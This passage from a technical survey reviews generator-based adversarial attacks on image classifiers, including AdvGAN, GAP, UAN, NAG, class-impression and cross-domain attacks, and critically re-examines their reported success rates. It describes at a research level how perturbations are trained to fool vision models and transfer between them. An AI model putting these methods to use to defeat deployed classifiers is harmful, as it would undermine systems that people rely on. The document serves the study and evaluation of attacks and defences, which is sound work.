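4. The generator trains against $f$, as in the semi-whitebox attack.

The local model has then learned how the victim responds to ordinary images, but the generator exploits its responses to perturbed ones. The two models may disagree about those. Dynamic distillation deals with this by training the generator and the local model in turns:

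1. With the local model fixed, the generator and discriminator train for a round, starting from their previous weights.
2. The attacker sends the new adversarial images to the victim and records its outputs.
3. With the generator fixed, the local model trains to match the victim on both the original and the adversarial images.

If a perturbation fools the local model but not the victim, step 3 corrects the local model's response, and the generator must find a different weakness. The table gives attack success rates on five victims.

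| Victim | Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | MNIST | 99.0% | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Model B | MNIST | 99.2% | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Model C | MNIST | 99.1% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 13.3% | 81.8% |

Static distillation did best on Model C, which had the same architecture as the local model. Dynamic distillation added only 7 points on Model C, compared with 63 on Model A. Much of its advantage may therefore come from compensating for a wrong guess about the victim's architecture.

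The generator's gradients come only from the local model, so its perturbations still have to transfer to the victim, although Xiao and colleagues present the method as a black-box attack that doesn't depend on transferability. The attacker also has to query the victim throughout training. Training on 10,000 images for 50 rounds, with one query per adversarial image in each round, would take 500,000 queries. Once trained, the generator needs no queries, but Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GE-AdvGAN*, point out that defences against queries can weaken the attack.

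### Evidence for and against the discriminator

Xiao and colleagues compared three losses on MNIST, all with a budget of 0.3. A loss similar to the ATN's, with a plain $L_2$ penalty and no discriminator, gave a success rate of 86.2%. Replacing the penalty with the hinge raised it to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%.

The last increase is surprising because the discriminator's loss doesn't depend on the classifier's output. Adding a competing goal can't raise the best success rate a generator could reach within the budget. The discriminator may have made training easier, helped the generator generalise to new images, or changed the balance between the other two losses. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has only one figure per loss and no repeated runs.

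By contrast, Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results when they added a discriminative loss to GAP's fooling loss for universal perturbations, though they published no numbers. GAP's scaling step already limits the size of the perturbation, so a discriminator may have added little except another restriction.

*Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) argues that a discriminator may be redundant when perturbations are tiny. A discriminator also makes it harder for training to converge, and an image that fools it may still look wrong to a person. In *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition* (2021), an attack on face recognition had a white-box success rate of 0.98 without the discriminator and 0.96 with it, although the paper's text says that removing the discriminator lowered the rate. Removing it also cut training from 20 to 15 minutes per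 epoch and allowed a learning rate ten times higher, but results deteriorated quickly as the permitted change per pixel grew.

The clearest evidence of what a discriminator contributes comes from text, where there is no natural equivalent of a pixel budget. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) compares generators trained with and without discriminators on two datasets, RT and IMDB:

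| Dataset | Success with | Success without | Valid texts with | Valid texts without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RT | 90.2% | 94.1% | 75% | 15% |
| IMDB | 93.9% | 94.3% | 73% | 12% |

Without discriminators, the generator can make a classifier label a supposedly positive text as negative by adding words such as "bad". The classifier's answer is then arguably correct. The discriminators discourage this while making the attacks only slightly less successful.

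There is similar evidence for images. In *NODE-AdvGAN*, Xie, Wu and He varied the loss weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 1 in attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Giving the adversarial loss more relative weight raised the success rate, while the discriminator and hinge losses kept the images closer to the originals.

A discriminator greatly increases the success of at least one attack. The attack in *SpoC* (2019) alters synthetic images so that a classifier attributes them to a particular camera model. Without its discriminator, the attack succeeded on at most 48% of images against one classifier and on fewer than 15% against each of three others. The discriminator probably helps because part of the attack's goal is to make the altered image resemble a photograph from a real camera.

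Apart from AdvGAN's MNIST test, the evidence suggests that a discriminator mostly makes the output more natural. It should matter most when the perturbation budget is loose or absent.

To test whether AdvGAN's images look natural, Xiao and colleagues showed pairs of images to 50 online workers and asked which of the two was more realistic. Each pair contained one of 100 photographs and an adversarial version of it that fooled Inception v3. Workers saw each pair for two seconds but had unlimited time to answer. They picked the adversarial image in 49.4% of 500 choices, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If the choices were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 54%.

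The $L_\infty$ budget in this study was only 0.01, about 2.5 brightness steps if pixels run from 0 to 1, which is less than a third of the CIFAR-10 budget and a thirtieth of the MNIST budget. FGSM or PGD images with changes this small might have passed the same test, but the study included no other attack. The results therefore don't show that the discriminator made the images look natural, or that people would miss the larger changes in the other experiments.

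### The MNIST challenge

AdvGAN's best-known result comes from a public competition. In *mnist challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited attacks on a digit classifier they had trained to resist PGD. They published its architecture and training code but kept its weights secret. Competitors submitted altered versions of the 10,000 MNIST test images, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. The score was the classifier's accuracy on the altered images, so a lower score meant a better attack.

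AdvGAN won this black-box competition, leaving the classifier with 92.76% accuracy. The classifier mislabelled 724 of 10,000 images, including any it would have misclassified without the attack. The runner-up, PGD run against three independently trained copies of the network, left the classifier with 93.54% accuracy, a difference of 78 images. Zhu and colleagues misreport AdvGAN's score as a 92.76% attack success rate.

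Xiao and colleagues also trained AdvGAN directly against the "public model" from the same group and reduced its accuracy to 88.93%. After the competition, Madry and colleagues released the secret model's weights and kept a leaderboard of white-box attacks on it until 2022. The leaderboard doesn't include AdvGAN's 88.93%, and the public model may be a different network from the secret one with the same design, so the comparison below is approximate.

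| Attack | Model | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| PGD, run by Xiao and colleagues | Public model | 93.66% |
| AdvGAN | Public model | 88.93% |
| 100-step PGD | Former secret model | 92.52% |
| 100-step PGD with 50 random restarts | Former secret model | 89.62% |
| Guided Local Attack (2021), the best entry | Former secret model | 88.00% |

AdvGAN outperformed PGD, so PGD had missed perturbations within the budget. A more thorough search helps: on the leaderboard, restarting PGD from 50 random points lowered accuracy by almost 3 points. AdvGAN was still a strong attack by this standard. But even the best entry failed on 88% of images, so AdvGAN probably failed mostly because the model it attacked was robust.

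Some classifiers have a proven bound on the error rate that any attack can cause. Croce and Hein found that the most resistant MNIST model in their evaluation has a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, so no generator that stays within the perturbation size covered by the proof could make it mislabel more than 6.68% of images.

### Attacks that ignore the defence

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN against three kinds of adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial examples. The first uses FGSM examples. The second, ensemble adversarial training, adds FGSM examples made on other networks. The third, iterative training, is the PGD-based method of Mądry and colleagues.

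The attacker in these tests didn't know about the defence. Xiao and colleagues trained the generator against an undefended classifier, then tested its images on a defended classifier with the same architecture. This is a transfer attack because the defended model wasn't used to train the generator, although they call it semi-whitebox.

AdvGAN had a higher success rate than both FGSM and an optimisation-based attack in 14 of the 15 combinations of network and defence. The exception was iterative training on Model B, where FGSM reached 9.0% and AdvGAN 6.6%. AdvGAN's rates were low, at 5.6% to 18.7% on MNIST and 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10.

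On CIFAR-10, all three attacks did best against networks defended by iterative training, which is odd because Croce and Hein found that the most robust defences build on this method. This may be because these networks make more mistakes even without an attack, which the figures would include if they count any wrong label.

In the black-box version of the test, AdvGAN trained on a distilled copy of the undefended victim, while FGSM and the optimisation attack used a different network as their surrogate. AdvGAN scored higher against every defence, but its attacker had extra information from querying the victim.

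An attack that ignores the defence shows little about what a determined attacker could do, because a defence may stop existing perturbations but leave the classifier open to new ones. Researchers therefore later called for testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. For a generator, the simplest adaptive attack is to train it against the defended model, as Xiao and colleagues did in their white-box MNIST test.

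Even that may not be enough if the defence relies on gradient masking, which hides useful gradients from the attacker. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount how researchers circumvented several such defences shortly after the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference accepted them. Masking is a particular problem for attack generators because they learn from the classifier's gradients. If a generator fails to train against a masked model, the model may still be easy to fool by another method.

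### What the successors changed

In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) changed the generator's input to random noise and features from the victim's last convolutional layer. The generator outputs a whole adversarial image. They reasoned that these features are more vulnerable to adversarial changes than pixels are, and that the generator would no longer need its own encoder. However, the attacker must run part of the victim for every image, so AdvGAN++ lacks AdvGAN's semi-whitebox property.

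Mangla and colleagues report these success rates on undefended models:

| Victim | AdvGAN | AdvGAN++ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model C (MNIST) | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| ResNet-32 (CIFAR-10) | 94.7% | 97.2% |
| Wide ResNet-34 (CIFAR-10) | 99.3% | 99.92% |

The gains are small, and the comparison may not be fair. AdvGAN++ is an untargeted attack, while Xiao and colleagues concentrated on targeted attacks, which are harder. Mangla and colleagues also give no numerical limit on the size of the changes, so the AdvGAN++ images may contain larger ones. They report bigger gains against defended models, such as 29.4% for AdvGAN++ and 16.0% for AdvGAN on a ResNet-32 trained on FGSM examples. Their table switches AdvGAN's results for iterative training with those for ensemble training, but AdvGAN++ scores higher on both even after correcting the order.

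GE-AdvGAN leaves the generator's input alone and changes the gradient that trains it, with the aim of improving transfer. In AdvGAN, the gradient of the adversarial loss comes from the surrogate's response to one adversarial image. Zhu and colleagues make ten randomly altered copies of that image, average their gradients and keep only the sign at each pixel:

$$g = -\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_{x_i} L(f(x_i),y)\Big), \qquad N=10.$$

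Backpropagation then passes $g$ into the generator in place of the usual gradient. To make each copy, the program adds a little noise to the image and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then multiplies the strength of each pattern by a random factor near 1 and converts the result back to pixels. Different classifiers are sensitive to different patterns, so averaging over the copies should make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate.

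Zhu and colleagues trained generators on four ImageNet surrogates and tested each on seven models, three of them adversarially trained. The budget was 16 brightness steps. Averaging their results over the six models other than the surrogate gives a direct measure of transfer:

| Surrogate | AdvGAN, surrogate | AdvGAN, other six | GE-AdvGAN, surrogate | GE-AdvGAN, other six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
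| Inception v3 | 54.7% | 37.6% | 95.9% | 81.0% |
| Inception v4 | 74.3% | 39.8% | 95.0% | 77.1% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 33.4% | 23.0% | 90.6% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 34.3% | 26.1% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

GE-AdvGAN's examples transferred to other models roughly two to three times as often as AdvGAN's, with slightly smaller perturbations. But this AdvGAN baseline is suspiciously weak. It fooled its own Inception v3 surrogate on only 54.7% of images, whereas Xiao and colleagues reported 100% success for targeted attacks on Inception v3 with a much smaller perturbation limit. Some of the improvement may come from fixing a poorly trained generator.

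NODE-AdvGAN keeps AdvGAN's losses and discriminator but replaces the generator with one that changes the image in several small steps. A neural ordinary differential equation (ODE) describes how the image changes over time, and a six-layer network $F_\theta$ gives the direction of change. With $N$ steps and a total time of $T$, each step computes

$$v_{k+1} = v_k + \frac{T}{N}\,F_\theta(v_k,t_k), \qquad v_0=x.$$

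NODE-AdvGAN resembles an iterative attack, except that a trained network supplies the direction and the attacker doesn't need the victim's gradient. Xie, Wu and He used five steps. In targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, NODE-AdvGAN had an average success rate of 96.9%, compared with 85.5% for AdvGAN, and caused less distortion. In untargeted white-box attacks on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, its gains ranged from 0.5 to 12.4 percentage points.

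*PAR-AdvGAN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also adds iteration to AdvGAN, using a method it calls progressive auto-regression, and reports better black-box attacks than the original AdvGAN.

Xie, Wu and He call the version with a separately tuned training budget NODE-AdvGAN-T. Its budget was 10 brightness steps in training and 15 in the attack. The table gives success rates for generators trained against VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

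| Unseen victim | AdvGAN | NODE-AdvGAN | NODE-AdvGAN-T |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG19 | 92.6% | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| ResNet18 | 46.3% | 52.6% | 77.0% |
| ResNet34 | 45.6% | 45.6% | 71.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 34.7% | 40.6% | 65.9% |
| DenseNet169 | 35.7% | 35.9% | 62.5% |

Here the smaller training budget improved transfer far more than the new generator did, and it also helped the original AdvGAN. However, Xie, Wu and He chose the value of 10 by measuring success on VGG19, ResNet18 and DenseNet169, all of which appear in the table. An attacker without access to the victims couldn't tune it that way. But the same value also raised success on unseen victims by an average of 18 points on Fashion-MNIST, and Xie, Wu and He reused it with other surrogates too, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on tuning to the test models.

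## Generators of universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced universal perturbations in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* and built the fixed pattern iteratively. Their algorithm starts with an empty pattern $v=0$ and goes through the training images one at a time. If $v$ already changes an image's label, it moves on to the next image. Otherwise, it finds the smallest extra change that would push the image across the classifier's decision boundary, adds that change to $v$, and brings $v$ back within the budget. It keeps going through the images until $v$ fools a chosen share of them.

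A generator can also produce universal perturbations if its input contains no information about the image. The attacker feeds it random noise $z$ and solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x+G_\theta(z)),y)\big], \qquad \|G_\theta(z)\|\le\epsilon.$$

Training draws the noise and the images independently, so the generator's output can't depend on the image it is added to. The generator can raise the average loss only by producing patterns that work on many images. After training, each new noise sample $z$ can give a different pattern in one forward pass, so the generator represents a distribution of patterns.

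Each run of the iterative method gives one pattern, and different runs can give different patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five patterns for the GoogLeNet classifier by reshuffling the training images. The normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. *NAG*, however, describes patterns from separate runs as very similar. Both descriptions can be right, because patterns that look alike can have an inner product near zero, as when a striped pattern moves sideways by a quarter of the distance between stripes.

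The objective above doesn't reward variety. If one value of $z$ gives the most effective pattern, a generator that outputs this pattern for every $z$ does at least as well as one whose outputs vary. Training may therefore require an extra loss term to produce a useful distribution of patterns.

### GAP with a fixed input

GAP's universal version avoids the issue by using only one input. Poursaeed and colleagues draw a noise image once and feed it to the generator throughout training, so the network's weights indirectly describe one pattern. They suggest that other inputs would give a diverse set of patterns, but they didn't measure this. The table compares GAP's fooling rates with the figures they quote for the iterative method.

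| Budget | Victim | GAP | Iterative method |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| $L_\infty=10$ | VGG-16 | 83.7% | 78.8% |
| $L_\infty=10$ | VGG-19 | 80.1% | 77.8% |
| $L_\infty=10$ | Inception | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| $L_2=2000$ | VGG-16 | 93.9% | 90.3% |
| $L_2=2000$ | VGG-19 | 94.9% | 84.5% |
| $L_2=2000$ | ResNet-152 | 79.5% | 88.5% |

The Inception row compares different classifiers, because GAP attacked Inception v3 and the iterative method attacked GoogLeNet, the first version of Inception. GAP did better on both VGG networks under both budgets but 9 points worse on ResNet-152.

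GAP's lead on the VGG networks doesn't show that a generator is a better way to find a single pattern, because the iterative method it is compared with adds up steps to the decision boundary and doesn't maximise the average loss. A fairer comparison would optimise the pixels of one pattern directly on GAP's loss. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes similar methods that run PGD on a shared pattern over small batches of images, but GAP's tables don't include one.

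Poursaeed and colleagues also trained targeted universal perturbations, designed to make the classifier give every image the same chosen label. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 10, their average success rate on Inception v3 was 52.0% over ten randomly chosen target classes. The rate was 74.1% for soccer ball and 61.8% for finch. The perturbations contained shapes resembling the target class.

### The universal adversarial network

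Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, drew new noise throughout training. Their universal adversarial network (UAN) turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation. For an untargeted attack, it minimises

$$\max\Big\{\log f_c(x+\delta)-\max_{i\ne c}\log f_i(x+\delta),\ 0\Big\}+\alpha\|\delta\|_p,$$

where $c$ is the classifier's original label for $x$, $f_i$ is the probability of class $i$, and $\alpha=4$. The first term falls to zero when another class catches up with $c$, leaving only the penalty on size. The program also scales each perturbation to fit the budget. It starts at about a tenth of the permitted size and raises the scale whenever the loss stops improving.

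The table gives the classifiers' error rates on validation images, with the same two budgets as GAP on ImageNet.

| Victim | No attack | UAN, $L_\infty$ | Iterative, $L_\infty$ | UAN, $L_2$ | Iterative, $L_2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-19 (CIFAR-10) | 8.8% | 66.6% | 57.2% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| ResNet-101 (CIFAR-10) | 6.3% | 85.1% | 76.0% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| DenseNet (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 75.9% | 76.7% |
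| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 29.0% | 84.6% | 82.3% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 21.6% | 88.1% | 87.9% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | 22.8% | 77.1% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 77.1% |

The UAN consistently outperformed the iterative method under $L_\infty$, but it did worse on four of the six classifiers under $L_2$, contrary to the claim by Hayes and Danezis that it was consistently better. They also compare the UAN's error rates with fooling rates from GAP and NAG, which favours the UAN because an error rate includes images that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway.

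Hayes and Danezis checked whether the UAN had learned more than one pattern by comparing its outputs for two noise vectors during training. The outputs' structural similarity, a score of how alike two images look that equals 1 for identical images, never rose above 0.8, while the average squared difference between their pixels kept growing. The outputs were therefore similar but not identical, even though the loss has no term that encourages variety.

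This variety had little effect on error rates. When Hayes and Danezis trained UANs on a fixed noise vector instead, the error rates of the three CIFAR-10 classifiers changed by at most one percentage point.

### NAG's diversity term

NAG, by Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, adds an explicit reward for variety. Its generator receives ten random numbers between $-1$ and $1$ and trains on the sum of two losses. The fooling loss is $-\log(1-q'_c)$, where $c$ is the label that the classifier gave the clean image and $q'_c$ is the probability it gives that label after the attack. The second is the diversity loss:

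$$L_d=-\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f(x_n+\delta_n),\,f(x_n+\delta_{n'})\big).$$

For a batch of $B$ images, the generator makes $B$ perturbations. The program adds one to each image, then shuffles the perturbations to make a second version of each image with a different perturbation. It runs the classifier on both versions, and $d$ is the cosine distance between the two vectors of class probabilities. Minimising $L_d$ increases this distance.

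Suppose a classifier has three classes and an image belongs to class 1. If two perturbations both produce the output $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$, the distance is 0. If the second produces $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$ instead, the distance is 0.74. NAG therefore rewards perturbations that lead to different wrong labels, and gives no reward for perturbations that look different but cause the same mistakes.

*NAG* similarly measures diversity by counting the labels needed to cover 95% of the classifier's predictions on 50,000 perturbed ImageNet images. On the VGG-F classifier, the count was 257 for ten NAG patterns taken together and 173 for the iterative method. More labels should mean that the attack depends less on a few dominant wrong answers.

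The count is an imperfect measure of how much the patterns themselves vary, because even a single pattern can send different images to many labels. It also rises when an attack fails. If a classifier used all 1,000 labels equally often, an attack that changed nothing would score 950. This matters for a test on ResNet-50 that varied the weight of the diversity loss:

| Weight of diversity loss | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
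|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

More weight on diversity raised the count but weakened the attack. Part of the increase must come from the images that kept their original labels, whose share rose from 11% to 24%. The VGG-F comparison is more convincing because both attacks fooled that classifier on about 94% of images.

Mopuri and colleagues also picked two noise vectors and generated patterns from ten points on the line between them. The patterns changed smoothly, in one example from circles to curtain-like folds to waves, and fooling rates stayed high throughout. This suggests that the generator had learned a continuous family of effective patterns.

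Despite this variety, NAG had a higher fooling rate than the iterative method on five of the six classifiers that both attacked, by 0.4 to 11.5 percentage points. On the sixth, VGG-16, its rate was 0.7 points lower. NAG's rates are averages over 100 random patterns per classifier. Both methods used 10,000 training images.

Training against several classifiers also helped NAG's patterns transfer. A generator trained against four classifiers fooled three others on 76.4% of images on average, while generators trained against one of the four fooled them on between 60% and 71%.

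### Training without real images

These generators learn from images like those the victim classifies, and the number of training images affects how often they fool it. NAG's fooling rate on ResNet-152 was 61.5% with 1,000 training images, 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000. An attacker might have a copy of the classifier but none of its data.

Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, replaced the data with "class impressions", synthetic images extracted from the classifier itself. Their method has two stages:

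1. The program starts with random pixels and repeatedly changes them to raise the classifier's score for a chosen class. It stops when the predicted probability reaches a level drawn at random between 55% and 99%, so that some images are harder to classify than others. Ten starting points for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 10,000 images.
2. A noise-fed generator trains on these images with the same two kinds of loss as NAG.

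In the first stage, the program raises a class's score before softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. Raising the probability directly can give poor images, because the probability also rises when the other classes' scores fall. While optimising an image, the program also rotates, rescales and crops it and adds noise, so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. The images contain recognisable textures and parts of objects but don't need to look like photographs, as long as the classifier responds to them as it would to real images.

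The table compares this method with Fast Feature Fool, an earlier data-free attack designed to over-activate the classifier's layers, and with two attacks that use real images. All four methods have an $L_\infty$ budget of 10. The transfer figures are averages over the 30 pairs in which the attacked classifier differs from the one used to make the pattern.

| Victim | Fast Feature Fool | Class impressions | Iterative, real data | NAG, real data |
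|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-F | 81.6% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| CaffeNet | 80.9% | 89.0% | 93.3% | 96.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 90.4% |
| VGG-16 | 47.1% | 71.6% | 78.3% | 77.6% |
| VGG-19 | 43.6% | 72.8% | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.8% | 60.7% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| White-box average | 56.6% | 77.0% | 84.3% | 88.3% |
| Transfer average | 36.0% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 62.6% |

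Mopuri and colleagues report a white-box average of 76.4%, which uses a figure of 69.45% for VGG-19, but another of their tables lists 72.84%. The lower figure is the transfer rate from VGG-19 to VGG-16 and looks like a copying error.

Class impressions raised the white-box average by 20 points over the earlier data-free attack. Mopuri and colleagues compare their results with the iterative method, but NAG is a better comparison for showing what real images add because its generator, losses and number of training images are nearly the same. The difference averages 11 points, but it is under 2 on VGG-F and 27 on ResNet-152, where class impressions were a much poorer substitute for real images.

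Mopuri and colleagues expected data-free patterns to transfer better between datasets because they are less tied to one set of images. Between classifiers on ImageNet, their patterns transferred better than those from the iterative method, but NAG's patterns transferred better still. Their patterns' advantage over the iterative method therefore probably comes from the generator or its losses, not the lack of data.

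*Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) later trained universal generators for small classifiers on "data impressions", another kind of synthetic image obtained from the trained model.

### How much the image matters

A generator that receives an image may make little use of it. Baluja and Fischer saw their perturbation ATNs add nearly the same pattern to every photograph, but they judged this only by eye. Poursaeed and colleagues write that their generator, which took images as input, converged on "simple patterns" that work for most images, but they also saw features of the input image in its perturbations.

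The terms used in the literature don't settle whether a generator gives every image the same perturbation. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) calls NAG's generator "input-agnostic", and that generator never receives an image. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), which tests generators on kinds of images they didn't train on, calls its own attack "instance-agnostic", but its generator does receive the image. The paper's definition of the term covers any function learned for a whole set of images, so an "instance-agnostic" attack can give different images different perturbations.

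GAP offers the closest thing to a test, because Poursaeed and colleagues trained both noise-fed and image-fed generators with an $L_\infty$ budget of 10:

| Attack | Noise-fed | Image-fed |
|---|---:|---:|
| VGG-16, untargeted | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19, untargeted | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception v3, untargeted | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Inception v3, targeted | 52.0% | 89.1% |

The image-fed generator's targeted success rate of 89.1% almost certainly means that it adapts its perturbation to the image. If it gave every image the same pattern, that pattern would be a universal perturbation with a success rate far above the 52.0% that GAP reached by training one deliberately. Hayes and Danezis's targeted universal perturbations succeeded on 53% to 65% of images against Inception v3, for three other randomly chosen classes. On the VGG networks, the differences are small and go in opposite directions,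 so they are no evidence of adaptation.

Even on Inception v3, the generator might only be choosing among a few stored patterns. A more direct test would be to add the perturbation made for one image to another image, or to replace every perturbation with their average, rescaled to the full budget where possible. A generator that ignores its input would do just as well after either change.

The classifier with score $|x_1|-1$ illustrates how a generator could adapt its perturbations to each image. Suppose half the images have $x_1=1.1$ and half have $x_1=-1.1$, and the generator subtracts 0.2 from $x_1$ in the first group and adds 0.2 in the second. These perturbations fool the classifier on every image. If each image instead receives the perturbation generated for a randomly chosen image, the success rate falls to 50%. The average perturbation is zero, so adding it to the images never fools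 the classifier.

Both tests need only a trained generator, the victim model and a batch of images. But neither Baluja and Fischer nor Poursaeed and colleagues report running them, and published results for other generators are hard to find.

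## Transfer without the victim's images or a trained surrogate

In most transfer tests, the attacker lacks the victim's weights but gets a lot of help from a surrogate that learned the same classes from the same images. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 attacks and finds that researchers tested nearly all of them this way.

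To test attacks without this help, they downloaded about two million pictures matching ImageNet's class names. They used some of them to train small single-class surrogates, then trained GAP's generator against these. The attacks lowered the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers by an average of only 11 to 21 percentage points, depending on the generator. A single-class surrogate learns far less than a 1,000-class classifier, so the missing labels, like the missing images, probably weakened the attack.

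### What the attacker lacks

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, classify 164 black-box attacks by the attacker's queries, the victim's replies, and the quality and amount of the attacker's data. They treat access to pretrained models as a further factor. Without queries, the attacker's position gets worse roughly in this order:

1. The attacker lacks the victim's weights but has a surrogate trained on the same images and labels.
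2. The attacker also lacks the victim's training images, so the generator trains on other pictures, such as paintings. In a harder version, the surrogate comes from another field too.
3. The attacker has no labels. The surrogate can still be a strong pretrained model, as in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025), which trains a generator against models that learned from unlabelled images.
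4. The attacker has no pretrained surrogate and must train one. Li et al. (2020), in *Practical No-Box Adversarial Attacks Against DNNs*, did this with only tens of images. Their attack cut the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition system to 15.4%.

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) goes further and uses neither a surrogate nor training data. These settings don't form a strict order, because an attacker without a pretrained surrogate may still have plenty of labelled images.

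The term "no-box" can refer to very different settings on this list. Li et al. use it for an attacker with a few images and no model. *SoK* (2024), another survey, uses "NoBox" as a synonym for the transfer setting. It follows Bose and colleagues, whose attacker knows what kind of classifier the victim is and has training data similar to the victim's.

### The relativistic loss

Naseer, Khan and colleagues introduced the cross-domain attack (CDA) in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. Its generator outputs a whole image, and the attack then clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The generator trains against a frozen classifier, which the paper confusingly calls a "discriminator". The training images don't need labels, because the classifier's prediction for the clean image can serve as the label $y$.

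The new part is the loss. Let $a$ be the classifier's raw class scores for the clean image and $a'$ its scores for the perturbed one. Plain cross-entropy uses only $a'$:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}=-\log\frac{e^{a'_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{a'_k-a'_y}\Big).$$

The relativistic loss replaces each score with its change, $a'_k-a_k$:

$$\ell_{\text{R}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{a_y-a_k}\,e^{a'_k-a'_y}\Big).$$

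The generator can't affect the clean scores, so $e^{a_y-a_k}$ is a fixed weight on each rival class. The weight is largest for the classes with the lowest clean scores. This cancels their initial disadvantage, so at first, raising an unlikely class's score helps the generator as much as raising the runner-up's.

Let $p'$ be the softmax of $a'$ and $r$ the softmax of $a'-a$. The gradients with respect to the score $a'_i$ are

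$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{CE}}}{\partial a'_i}=p'_i-[i=y],\qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{R}}}{\partial a'_i}=r_i-[i=y],$$

where $[i=y]$ is 1 for the original class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are three classes, the clean scores are $(4,1,0)$ and the original label is class 1. The table gives the gradients before any perturbation and after one that changes the scores to $(2,3,0)$.

| Scores $a'$ | Cross-entropy gradient | Relativistic gradient |
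|---|---|---|
| $(4,1,0)$ | $(-0.064,\ 0.047,\ 0.017)$ | $(-0.667,\ 0.333,\ 0.333)$ |
| $(2,3,0)$ | $(-0.741,\ 0.705,\ 0.035)$ | $(-0.984,\ 0.867,\ 0.117)$ |

Before the attack, the relativistic gradient on class 1 is ten times larger than the cross-entropy gradient. With 1,000 classes, it starts at 0.999 for every image, however confident the classifier is. It remains at least as large as the cross-entropy gradient if $y$ is the top class on the clean image, because every weight $e^{a_y-a_k}$ is then at least 1.

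Naseer and colleagues claim that the relativistic gradient is also larger when the classifier gets an image wrong, but this can be false if $y$ is the true label. With clean scores of $(0,3,0)$ and true class 1, the initial gradient with respect to the class 1 score has size 0.955 under cross-entropy and 0.667 under the relativistic loss.

They credit the larger gradients with more efficient training and stronger attacks. But they measured gradient size in an iterative attack on 100 images, and they train the generator with Adam, an optimiser that largely cancels the overall scale of the gradients. A more likely benefit is that the loss gives images the classifier is very sure about more weight relative to the others. GAP's outer logarithm has a similar effect, so comparing the two losses would have been informative, but the published comparison uses plain cross-entropy.

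The relativistic loss is only for untargeted attacks. CDA's targeted loss adds the cross-entropy on the clean image to the usual cross-entropy for the target class. The added term doesn't depend on the generator, so it contributes no gradient and training is the same as with plain cross-entropy. Later work on targeted transfer uses other losses.

### From paintings to photographs

Naseer and colleagues trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics images or 10,000 chest X-rays, and on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images for comparison. They tested the relativistic loss by training generators on paintings against ResNet-152. It raised the fooling rates on four unseen ImageNet classifiers from 66–79% to 75–87%, an average gain of 8 points.

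The next table gives fooling rates on ImageNet's validation images with an $L_\infty$ budget of 10 brightness steps. The last column is for the iterative universal perturbation, which was made with ImageNet images.

| Surrogate | Unseen victim | Paintings | Comics | ImageNet | Iterative universal |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 73.1% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 47.9% | 58.2% | 52.6% | 63.4% |
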